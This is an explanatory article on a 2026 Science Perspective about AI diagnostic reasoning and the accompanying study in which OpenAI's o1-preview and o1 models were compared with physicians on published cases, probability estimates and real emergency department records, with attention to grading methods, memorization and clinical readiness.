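# The 2026 Science Perspective on AI and physician-level diagnostic reasoning

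## What did the Science article say?

Researchers have been building computer programs to diagnose illness since the 1950s. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in the journal Science that developers should test such programs on complex patient cases, and developers have done so ever since. The programs did poorly for decades. That changed with large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In spring 2026 Science published a study in which later OpenAI models matched or outscored doctors on most of a series of clinical tests. *AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?*, a two-page commentary published beside the study, accepts the result and argues that accurate diagnosis does not by itself make a system fit for use on patients.

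### The article and its authors

Ashley M. Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse, both of Flinders University in South Australia, wrote the commentary. Hopkins is an associate professor who leads the university's Clinical Cancer Epidemiology Lab. Cornelisse is a PhD candidate who studies whether generative AI tools are safe and accurate in health care. The article appeared in Science on 30 April 2026 (volume 392, pages 466 to 467). People often remember it as a May article because the news coverage came then. Flinders University announced it on 6 May in a public statement, *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks*, and trade outlets reused the statement's quotations.

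The article is a Perspective, which Science's brochure describes as commentary by scientists on scientific developments. The brochure lists Perspectives with the journal's news and editorial coverage, separately from peer-reviewed research articles. The journal invited Hopkins and Cornelisse to comment on the study, according to The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*. They therefore ran no experiment of their own, and their factual claims about what AI can do or what harm it has done rely on other people's research.

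Most of that support comes from a study published alongside the Perspective, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first released it as a preprint in 2024, sixteen months before Science published it, under a title that began with "Superhuman performance". The team, mostly physicians and computer scientists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Harvard and Stanford, ran six experiments. Five used written cases and covered diagnosis, choosing tests, writing up clinical reasoning, estimating probabilities and deciding on treatment. The other used the records of real patients from the Beth Israel emergency department in Boston.

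### The terms, through one patient

Suppose a 61-year-old woman named Ruth comes to an emergency department two days after a long flight, short of breath and with an ache in her chest. In a first assessment called triage, a nurse asks what brought her in, takes her pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and decides how urgently a doctor must see her. Ruth has a blood clot in her lung, which can kill quickly, but the nurse mistakes it for a chest infection and sends her to the waiting room. The nurse has under-triaged her, or rated her as less urgent than she is.

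The doctor who eventually sees Ruth draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain her illness. Pneumonia might come first, then a clot, then heart failure. Blood tests and a scan reorder the list, and only one serious possibility may remain by the time the hospital admits her. In their emergency experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked the model and two senior doctors for a differential at three points: triage, the first evaluation by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they provided the information in the patient's record at that point.

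Unlike GPT-4, the models in the study are reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Both The Medical Republic and Aged Care Insite's *Researchers urge caution as diagnostic AI outpaces regulation* credit o1-preview with the emergency department result, but Brodeur and colleagues used its successor, o1, for that experiment.

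The researchers graded each list of diagnoses mainly with the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A list that contains Ruth's exact diagnosis gets 5, a list with something very close gets 4, and a list with nothing near it gets 0. The researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as a success. The score doesn't depend on where the right answer appears on the list. allenlimd pointed this out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also ran as an online letter at Science. If a model listed the clot ninth, after eight conditions that Ruth does not have, the list would still score 5, though it might be of little use to a doctor with time to pursue only two possibilities.

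A score also needs to be compared with a physician baseline, which is what doctors achieve on the same task. Brodeur and colleagues complained that most earlier studies of LLMs in diagnosis had no such baseline. Their own baselines vary in strength. In the emergency experiment, the doctors worked on the same patients as the model, and the graders did not know whose list they were reading. allenlimd noted that the comparison scores for the other five experiments came from earlier publications.

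Ruth's case could reach a model in several forms. A teacher might write it up as a vignette, a patient case prepared for teaching or testing, leaving out irrelevant details. If it were strange enough, it might become a clinicopathological conference (CPC), one of the difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes with the final diagnosis. Or a researcher might pull her actual record months later, with its abbreviations and gaps, which is closer to how the emergency experiment worked. In all of these, the patient's outcome is already known. A prospective study would enrol patients like Ruth as they arrive, from a planned start, and follow what happens to them. Unlike a test on old records, it can show whether the software changed anyone's care.

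Then there is the question of what job the software does. If it puts "consider a clot in the lung" on the doctor's screen and leaves the rest to the doctor, it is clinical decision support: software that advises a clinician, who makes the decision and answers for it. An AI agent would take a series of actions towards a goal, perhaps reading Ruth's record unprompted, proposing the scan, and revising its view when the result comes back. (Coverage of the Brodeur study also carried a forecast that such agents will be common in emergency departments within ten years.)

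AI advice can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. For example, a tired doctor might accept an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia without looking further. The University of Adelaide's *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* (2024) described this as being blind to the AI's errors. It attributed the danger to companies developing and selling these systems faster than anyone has learned how they affect clinicians' decisions.

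### From matching doctors to working beside them

Hopkins and Cornelisse begin by conceding that AI can match doctors on some clinical reasoning tasks. Cornelisse told The Medical Republic that AI has moved past medical exams and "can reason through real messy emergency department cases as well as experienced doctors". In Flinders University's statement, Hopkins said AI performed similarly to doctors, particularly on the scenarios that medical schools use to train them. The university described this as a shift from tools that answer simple questions to algorithms capable of what Cornelisse called seemingly human-like clinical reasoning, at least on text.

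"As well as" is a more modest claim than "superhuman", and it seems the safer reading. allenlimd observed that the model's lead in the emergency department was widest at triage, and that by the time of admission its difference from one of the two doctors was no longer statistically significant. allenlimd also attributed much of the largest gap in the written tests to marking schemes that reward long answers. These points don't undermine the Perspective's premise, because even an AI that only equals a senior doctor at diagnosis from text would raise the question in the article's title.

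The article says that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". The university's statement lists some of the differences, including physical examination, listening to the patient, knowing the medical and social context, and taking responsibility for what follows. In Ruth's case, the best clue might be a swollen calf. A doctor at the bedside might see it in seconds, but a model that reads only the notes can't detect it if the nurse didn't look at her legs or didn't write down the swelling.

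Newer models are closing part of this gap. According to Aged Care Insite, the authors acknowledge that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also take in images, audio and video. A camera could in principle show a model Ruth's leg. But a score on typed cases is weak evidence of how well a model reads a video of a breathless woman, and the authors want evaluation to keep up with each new kind of input. Cornelisse asked for tests in supervised settings that resemble real care and include visual and audio data. Extra inputs don't solve the problem of responsibility, because they don't make a model answerable to a patient or a court.

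The Perspective therefore presents AI as a collaborator, with clinicians still accountable for the decision. Hopkins spoke of "genuine opportunities to support clinicians", and said integration needs to be deliberate and controlled while various bodies work out who is legally, professionally and morally responsible for an AI's decisions. Cornelisse told The Medical Republic that AI is probably safer where a trained clinician can interpret the output, recognise when it is wrong and decide what to do, and that clinicians will need substantial training for this. The clinician, the hospital and the software developer should each have defined responsibilities.

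The authors allow an exception for some well-defined tasks, where AI alone may do better than a doctor and an AI together. This matters because the case for a human supervisor assumes that the supervisor improves the result. That assumption could fail because of automation bias or because a doctor overrules correct advice. To test it, Cornelisse wants studies that compare AI alone, clinicians without AI, and clinicians with it. Without the AI-only group, a trial could show that AI helps doctors but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

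### What accuracy leaves out

The article's central claim is that accuracy on a defined task is only one part of readiness for clinical use. In a passage quoted by The Medical Republic, the authors require that clinical AI also produce "equitable, cost-effective, and safe outcomes", backed by accountability, transparency and continuing monitoring. They treat effectiveness as separate from diagnostic skill. In its statement, Flinders University ranked improvement in real patient outcomes above exam scores, benchmarks and demonstrations as the measure of success. An AI might correctly identify Ruth's clot without making a difference, because her doctor had already ordered the scan or the scanner had a four-hour queue.

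Brodeur and colleagues make a similar point. They call their emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency department decisions often depend more on how urgently a patient needs care, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately than on the exact diagnosis.

The authors point to history in discussing equity. Cornelisse cited a health care algorithm that gave too little care to Black patients, an error that he said affected millions of people. He also worried that because developers have trained most large LLMs on American data, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, and people from other cultural and linguistic backgrounds, may be poorly represented in what the models learned. A model that does well on the majority of patients can have a high average score even if it does badly on a small group. He therefore advised hospitals to obtain good local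 data on a system's performance before deploying it.

The authors say safety depends partly on scope, because a system that has proved accurate on one task may go beyond it once people are using it. Their example is ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI did not design it for triage, but it attempted triage anyway and underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies in an independent test. The authors ask developers to define what a system is and isn't for, and to publish human benchmarks for the quality of its answers. According to Aged Care Insite, they reason that without a defined task and a human comparator, nobody can tell whether a tool is improving care or endangering it. That seems right, since an under-triage rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often nurses make the same mistake on the same cases.

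Public accounts discuss cost less, but the Brodeur study shows why it belongs on the list. In one written case, which turned out to be Crohn disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. In practice, a hospital would have to pay for those tests and a patient would have to undergo them. allenlimd found that the graders still rated the plan "helpful" because the scale had no way to deduct marks for needless tests.

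Monitoring is needed because the field changes quickly. The models, the patients and the ways staff use the software all change, so a result from the year of approval becomes outdated. Cornelisse compared AI with doctors, whom health systems do not let practise without supervision and evaluation, and said AI should meet comparable standards. The comparison points towards some form of certification. He also suggested that people ask whether they trust the system that deploys and evaluates an AI, rather than whether they trust the AI itself.

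### Where the commentary and the study part ways

There is little dispute about the next step. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials in both their abstract and their discussion, and they also want monitoring frameworks. The two articles differ more in which mistake they emphasize. The Brodeur team writes that people sometimes see AI decision support as high-risk, but that wider use might reduce the enormous human harm and financial cost of diagnostic error, delay and lack of access. On that view, waiting also harms patients, because some, like Ruth, sit in waiting rooms with a clot that a model would have flagged. Hopkins and Cornelisse put more weight on harm from systems that hospitals or companies adopt too early, because a flaw in one widely used algorithm affects a great many people at once.

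Neither article establishes how often the software helps, how often it misleads, or whether doctors can tell the difference, so it remains unclear which worry should count for more. Meanwhile, people are already using AI for medical advice. Cornelisse told The Medical Republic that hundreds of millions of patients consult ChatGPT about their health each week, and that consumer AI is being used for work nobody has validated it to do.

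## How accurately did GPT-4 and o1-preview diagnose written cases?

On 70 difficult published cases that both models attempted, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or something very close 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. This was the first of five experiments in which Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview written cases. There is fairly good evidence that o1-preview improved on GPT-4 at diagnosis. Whether it beat doctors is harder to judge, because the doctors' scores come from separate, earlier studies. The model's lead over them was very large on treatment decisions but statistically uncertain on diagnosis.

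### The New England Journal cases

Ledley and Lusted's 1959 article used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to explain how physicians reason, and it began the custom of testing diagnostic programs on complex cases. Developers have taken most of their test cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). Richard Cabot introduced the series in 1923, as Buckley, Conci and colleagues recount in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). At each conference, an expert at Massachusetts General Hospital hears a patient's history and early test results and reasons aloud towards a diagnosis.

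In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (2023), Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman tested GPT-4 on 70 CPCs. GPT-4 listed the final diagnosis in 45 of them (64%) and ranked it first in 27 (39%). They noted that two older diagnosis programs had found the right answer in 58% to 68% of such cases in a 2022 evaluation. That evaluation used a looser measure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4 was not obviously much better than the older programs on this kind of case.

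Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview all 143 diagnostic CPCs from 2021 to September 2024. Two co-authors, the internists Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, graded its lists independently, agreed on 84% of them and settled the rest by discussion. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases (112 of 143) and ranked it first in 52%.

The team then asked o1-preview which tests it would order next. Seven cases had no suitable answer. In the other 136, the graders judged the plan correct in 87.5%, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5% (two cases). In one of those two, doctors treating a woman with encephalopathy (disturbed brain function) made progress by measuring the ammonia in her blood. o1-preview proposed a 20-item work-up that included a bone marrow biopsy but no ammonia test. Peter Brodeur, the study's co-first author, acknowledged in a press release quoted by TechTarget that a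 model can get the top diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same 70 cases

The 78.3% and 88.6% figures are both correct, but they use different criteria and cover different sets of cases. The 78.3% is the share of all 143 cases in which the list contained the correct diagnosis itself. The 88.6% also gives credit for a very close diagnosis, and covers only the 70 cases from 2021 and 2022 that GPT-4 had already attempted. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) gives 97.9% for the full set when "near-miss" diagnoses count. That figure must reflect an even looser standard, because it leaves only three failures in 143 cases, and o1-preview missed the "very close" standard in eight of the 70 alone.

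These pass marks come from the Bond score, where an exact match earns a 5 and a very close one a 4. Graders give a 3 for something closely related that might have helped, a 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and a 0 when nothing is close; the scale has no 1. A 4 can be generous. In one of Kanjee and colleagues' cases, the bacterium Listeria had infected the patient's heart muscle. GPT-4 listed ten heart conditions, starting with Lyme carditis, but didn't mention Listeria. It got a 4, although a doctor needs to know the organism to choose an antibiotic.

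o1-preview succeeded on 62 of the 70 cases (88.6%) and GPT-4 on 51 (72.9%). Because both models read the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues compared them with McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the cases on which one model succeeded and the other failed. Some CPCs are much harder than others, and a case that both models solve or both miss gives no reason to prefer either.

The preprint doesn't include those counts, but its p-value of 0.015 fits a split of 14 to 3:

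| | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1-preview succeeded** | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| **o1-preview failed** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | 51 | 19 | 70 |

If the two models were equally good, each of the 17 split cases would be like a coin toss, and a result at least as lopsided as 14 to 3 would occur 1–2% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of improvement, but it depends on a few judgements. If the graders had marked down three of o1-preview's 14 wins, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Graders do disagree that much, as Kanjee and Crowe initially gave the same score to only 46 of GPT-4's 70 lists.

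Case 37-2021 is one of the cases that GPT-4 missed and o1-preview solved. The patient had anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease. GPT-4 ranked coccidioidomycosis (a fungal infection also called Valley fever) first, followed by lupus and eight other conditions. None was close to the correct diagnosis, and GPT-4 scored 0. o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first and scored 5.

o1-preview also outscored GPT-4 on case 36-2021, a skin infection with the bacterium Erysipelothrix. GPT-4 suggested other bacterial infections and scored 3. o1-preview scored 5, but it ranked the right infection third, behind anthrax and tularaemia, so someone who acted on its first choice would have treated the patient for anthrax.

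### How doctors do on these cases

The preprint has no doctors' scores for the CPCs. The best available comparison is from *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 American internists on 302 CPCs. Each doctor could list up to ten diagnoses per case. Their lists included the right diagnosis 33.6% of the time when they worked unaided and 44.4% of the time with internet search and reference works. Lists from a Google model built for the task included it 59.1% of the time.

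The journal version of the Brodeur study uses a physician comparison of this kind. allenlimd reports that it covers 101 cases shared with an earlier study of doctors, and that o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first in 66.3% of them and in its top ten in 81.2%. The earlier study is presumably the one by McDuff and colleagues, whose set has 101 cases from 2021 to 2023. The gap between 81% and about 44% is too large for differences in grading to explain.

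The comparison is still with generalists, often working outside their field. Only about half of the 302 cases were in internal medicine, and the rest included neurology, paediatrics and psychiatry. Buckley and colleagues tested a later system, Dr. CaBot, against a tougher standard, the experts who speak at the conferences. CaBot runs on OpenAI's o3 model, searches the medical literature and is given two similar past cases before it writes. Five internists read its written differentials alongside the original experts', without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, and on average they rated CaBot's work higher. o1-preview had none of CaBot's tools, so the result doesn't show how it would have done against the same experts. But the result makes it hard to argue that the models look good here only because the doctors were weak.

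### Writing up the reasoning

In the second experiment, the researchers used 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme of virtual patients. Each case has four stages (triage, questions about symptoms, physical examination and tests), which made 80 responses. Two internists graded them with the Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) score, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. For full marks, a doctor must summarise the case, give a ranked differential, explain the leading diagnosis and address the alternatives.

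o1-preview got a perfect 10 on 78 of the 80 responses. GPT-4 had managed 47, attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) 28 and residents (doctors still in specialist training) 16. The doctors' scores come from an earlier experiment with 21 attendings and 18 residents, each of whom wrote up a single case, according to Healio's *ChatGPT demonstrates greater clinical reasoning vs physicians* (2024).

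The 78 out of 80 result is strong evidence that o1-preview documents its reasoning thoroughly, but weaker evidence that the reasoning is better. The R-IDEA scale grades written notes, usually those of trainees. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, for instance, describes clinicians applying it to residents' admission notes at two American medical schools. A busy doctor may reason well but write only two lines, and a model can write a complete, well-organised explanation that is wrong. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reported that in the earlier experiment GPT-4 outscored the doctors overall but had more instances of incorrect reasoning.

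The same experiment included a measure closer to patient safety, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that the model listed from the triage information alone in 18 of the cases. These diagnoses are dangerous enough that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely, as with the clot in Ruth's lung. o1-preview's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. With 16 to 18 responses per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, but it found none as large as the gap in documentation.

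### Deciding on treatment

The study's most quoted number comes from its third experiment, which used five "Grey Matters" cases. These test decisions about what to do next for a patient rather than diagnosis. A panel of 25 physicians had helped develop the cases and the scoring for an earlier trial. o1-preview answered each case once, and its median score was 86% in the preprint and 89% in the journal version. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, also uses the 89% figure. The median was 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources such as internet search.

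These doctors' scores come from Goh, Gallo and colleagues' trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 practising physicians took part, some of them with help from GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues compared the groups using a statistical model that accounts for some cases being harder than others and for the same doctor answering several. They estimated that o1-preview scored 49 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 66 points.

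Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the marking is a more serious worry. allenlimd looked at a question about a patient losing weight without trying and found that its scoring offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food, and wrong or excessive tests lose no points. One question, on antibiotics, gives zero for clinically wrong choices, but most of the marks are for adding things. Practising doctors got about a third of the marks on a test of ordinary practice, so the mark scheme probably credits far more than doctors normally write down.

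I don't think length can explain everything, though.

GPT-4 also writes at length when asked, yet it scored half as much as o1-preview. Some of the extra items may be useful, since a long plan might remind a doctor of something forgotten. Regrading the answers with deductions for needless tests would show how much of o1-preview's lead remains. Until someone does that, the gap between 89% and 34% is better read as a difference in thoroughness than as a difference in judgement between the model and doctors.

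### Six unpublished cases

The fourth experiment tested diagnosis again, using six cases adapted from a 1994 study of four diagnostic programs. Researchers have never released the cases, so that nobody could memorise them. o1-preview had to give three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part, so a doctor could earn a good score even with the wrong final diagnosis.

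o1-preview's median was 97%, GPT-4's 92% and that of doctors with conventional resources 74%. The statistical model put o1-preview 20 points ahead of the doctors, but with a confidence interval from 0.4 points behind to 41 points ahead (p = 0.055). By the usual convention that is not a significant difference.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the size of the experiment, since o1-preview answered each of six cases once, giving only six scores to compare with the doctors'. GPT-4 had a smaller lead over the same doctors in the original trial, but that lead was significant, at 16 points with an interval of 2 to 30, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Since o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4, it probably also did better than these doctors, but six cases are too few to show by how much. They are also too few to show whether o1-preview did better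 than GPT-4, because its estimated 4-point lead had an interval running from 19 points behind to 28 ahead.

### Estimating probabilities

Doctors also have to judge how likely a disease is, and how far a test result should change their minds. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, had put such questions to 553 American practitioners: 290 residents, 202 attendings and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, later tried GPT-4. For the fifth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview the same questions 100 times each and compared the answers with ranges from the scientific literature. A selection of the median estimates shows how uneven the results were:

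| Probability of disease | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before testing | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Breast cancer, before testing | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive test | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

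The breast cancer question shows why people find this hard. If two or three women in every thousand have the disease, most positive results are false, because even a good test gives some false alarms among the other 997 or so. The typical practitioner put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 50%. o1-preview's estimate was just below the reference range.

o1-preview improved most clearly on GPT-4 in cardiac ischaemia, where poor blood flow leaves the heart short of oxygen. Across the 12 estimates in the preprint's results, o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners on 11. This is a real advantage, but the practitioners' estimates were often very wrong. On the urinary infection question, o1-preview's estimate of 90% was badly wrong, and further out than the practitioners' estimates. A doctor who relied on it would treat many patients for infections they didn't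 have.

### Doctors from earlier studies

Brodeur and colleagues describe their comparison group as hundreds of physicians, but most of them came from the probability survey. The larger claims are based on scores from far fewer physicians: 39 wrote up the Healer cases, 92 took part in the trial with the management cases, and 50 took part in the trial with the unpublished diagnostic cases.

None of the doctors took the test alongside o1-preview, and allenlimd lists several ways this could distort the gap. For instance, different graders may have marked more strictly, and medical practice may have changed in the meantime. The graders in the new experiments also saw only one model's answers, so they could not grade the doctors and the model blind. Where the old answers survive, the team could fix this fairly easily by mixing them with the model's, hiding the source and having the same people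 grade everything, as it did with its emergency patients.

The use of old scores matters more for some results than others. Stricter marking might account for a few points on the unpublished cases, enough to matter because that result is already borderline. It is unlikely to explain the gap between 34% and 86%, and it doesn't affect the probability estimates, which the researchers compared with fixed reference ranges.

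### Could the model have memorised the answers?

The New England Journal cases are public, and OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so o1-preview might have recalled some diagnoses from training instead of working them out. To check, Brodeur and colleagues split the 143 CPCs at October 2023, when the model's pretraining data ends. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

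Those percentages correspond to 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. Because there were so few later cases, a rough 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from a 10-point improvement on the later cases to a 23-point decline. Memory is unlikely to account for most of the score, because accuracy would then have collapsed after the cutoff, but it could still have added 10 or even 20 points. Both conclusions assume that the later cases are about as hard as the earlier ones.

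The comparison with GPT-4 is more vulnerable to memorization than the overall score. All 70 of its cases were published in 2021 and 2022, before o1-preview's training cutoff. Kanjee and colleagues had chosen that period because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. All 70 cases could therefore have been in o1-preview's training data, while GPT-4's probably included a minority at most, so some of o1-preview's 11-case lead might come from memorization. Comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its cutoff can't test this, because none of the 70 was published after it.

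Other researchers have looked for memorised text directly. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. No model reproduced it, even in the closest matches. Such tests detect little beyond word-for-word recall. A model might be unable to reproduce any sentence of a report and still have learned from it the link between an odd set of symptoms and a rare disease. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark based on hospital records, notes that tests that examine only a model's answers can't rule out exposure that shaped the model without leaving text it can recite.

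There are still good reasons to doubt that memory explains most of the results. o1-preview solved 25 of 34 cases that appeared after its pretraining cutoff, and it scored 97% on the six unreleased cases. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer CPCs when they tested later models. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey judged contamination unlikely but impossible to exclude. He thought only a prospective study could avoid the problem, because its cases would not have existed when the model was trained.

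### Tidy cases and untidy ones

The way a CPC is written helps a model a good deal, even one with no memory of the case, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. Buckley and colleagues measured part of this help by giving o3 cases one event at a time. After the first event, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases, and by the fifth event its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. They also removed normal findings, such as a clear scan, because a doctor has to think of looking for them. This lowered the models' first-choice accuracy by only two or three points, so the hints in negative results seem to matter less than one might expect.

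CPCs are also chosen to be unusual. *AI Consilium* (2026), which evaluates models on 190 of them, warns against reading its results as performance in routine practice. The bias could work in either direction. Rare diseases are hard for doctors who have never seen one, but the training data of a model trained on the medical literature probably covers them all. The model might do less well on common illnesses with vague symptoms.

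Some of the most useful later evidence comes from referral letters that no journal had edited. Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, now running on the newer GPT-5.4, letters for 72 patients whose doctors had failed to find a diagnosis. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). However, for 46 of the 72 patients, the answer counted as correct was only the specialists' leading hypothesis. Among the 26 with an established diagnosis, CaBot named it in 13. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, it found the specific answer in eight (31%). That is impressive for patients whom extensive investigation had failed to diagnose, but it is far below the scores that models get on published cases.

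## Did o1 outperform doctors on real emergency patients?

Working from triage notes, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or something very close for 51 of 76 real emergency patients. Two doctors who read the same notes did so for 42 and 38. o1 was still ahead at the two later points in the visit, though at admission it led one doctor by only two patients. This is fairly good evidence that the model's diagnostic skill carries over from published cases to ordinary hospital records. It is much weaker evidence that o1 beats emergency physicians, because both doctors were internists and naming the diagnosis is only part of emergency work.

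The experiment avoids two problems with the written cases. The records were private, so o1 almost certainly hadn't seen them in training, and no journal editor had tidied them. Thomas Buckley, the study's other co-first author, called this experiment the most important of the six, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. Adam Rodman, a senior author, had expected it to be fun but not to work very well, according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026).

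### How the experiment worked

Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who came to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The team couldn't retrieve one record, which left 79 patients in the preprint. The version in Science has 76.

For each patient, the team extracted what staff had written at three points:

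- **Triage:** the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and means of arrival, with the nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis and urgency rating.
- **Emergency physician:** the doctor's account of the history, examination and decision-making, plus laboratory results and imaging reports.
- **Admission:** the ward or intensive care team's own history, examination, assessment and plan.

When a resident had written the notes at either of the later points, the team added the supervising doctor's version.

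The task would have changed a lot as Ruth's record grew. At triage, o1 would have had a few lines about a breathless 61-year-old, along with the nurse's mistaken suspicion of a chest infection. By the second point, a scan report might have named the clot, and at admission the ward team's assessment would probably name it too. The later stages therefore partly test whether a reader can recognise a diagnosis somebody else has already made.

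Angelo wrote that the model received each case exactly as it appeared in the health record. That is a fair description of the wording, but the team chose which fields to include, and nurses and doctors had already decided what to write down. According to Smithsonian magazine, the researchers think the model might do worse with more data, such as the record of a hospital stay of several days.

The team gave the same material to o1, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training) and two board-certified internists. Each internist produced 237 lists of possible diagnoses, one for each patient at each point. Some accounts, including Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* and Angelo's, wrongly identify the o1 model as o1-preview.

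A grader might easily recognise a model's list by its style, so the team rewrote every list. A program picked out the individual diagnoses, and a separate LLM spelled out abbreviations, turning "PE" into "pulmonary embolism". The team then rebuilt each answer as a plain ranked list of up to five diagnoses. Adrian Haimovich, an emergency physician on the team, compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one error, in which a differential had become a list of follow-up tests.

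Rodman and Zahir Kanjee, who had also graded the New England Journal cases, rated the lists using the Bond score. They had also set the answer key. Each read every patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis, and they settled disagreements in person. The key depended on the hospital's eventual diagnosis, so if the hospital never discovered what was wrong with a patient, a correct guess would have counted as a failure.

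To test the blinding, both graders also guessed whether a human or a model had produced each list. They answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding was successful, and it seems to have mostly worked. However, they report one grader's accuracy as 14.8%, and that grader guessed on only 16.5% of lists. If the 14.8% is a share of all the lists, about nine in ten of those guesses were right, and the grader identified the source of roughly one list in seven. If the other grader's accuracy of 2.7% was calculated the same way, most of that grader's guesses were wrong. Recognising this many lists might have shifted a few borderline scores, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps at triage.

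### The scores

epocrates and eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* give the published triage figures, and allenlimd gives those for admission. The middle row of this table uses the preprint's 79 patients. The counts follow from the percentages, and the ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method.

| Point in the visit | Patients | o1 | First internist | Second internist |
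|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 76 | 51: 67.1% (56–77%) | 42: 55.3% (44–66%) | 38: 50.0% (39–61%) |
| Emergency physician | 79 | 55: 69.6% (59–79%) | 48: 60.8% (50–71%) | 40: 50.6% (40–61%) |
| Admission | 76 | 62: 81.6% (71–89%) | 60: 78.9% (69–87%) | 53: 69.7% (59–79%) |

The preprint's triage figures are slightly lower, at 65.8% for o1 and 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. The difference hardly matters, because at triage and at admission the number of successes for o1 and for each doctor differs by at most one between the two versions.

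allenlimd describes the triage figures as the share of patients for whom the right diagnosis came first on the list. In fact a match anywhere among the five counted. The limit of five makes this a fairer contest than the written cases, where a model could list as many conditions as it liked. It may not have removed the advantage of longer lists altogether, because a doctor who stopped at three possibilities had fewer chances to be right than a model that used all five places. The preprint doesn't give the length of the lists.

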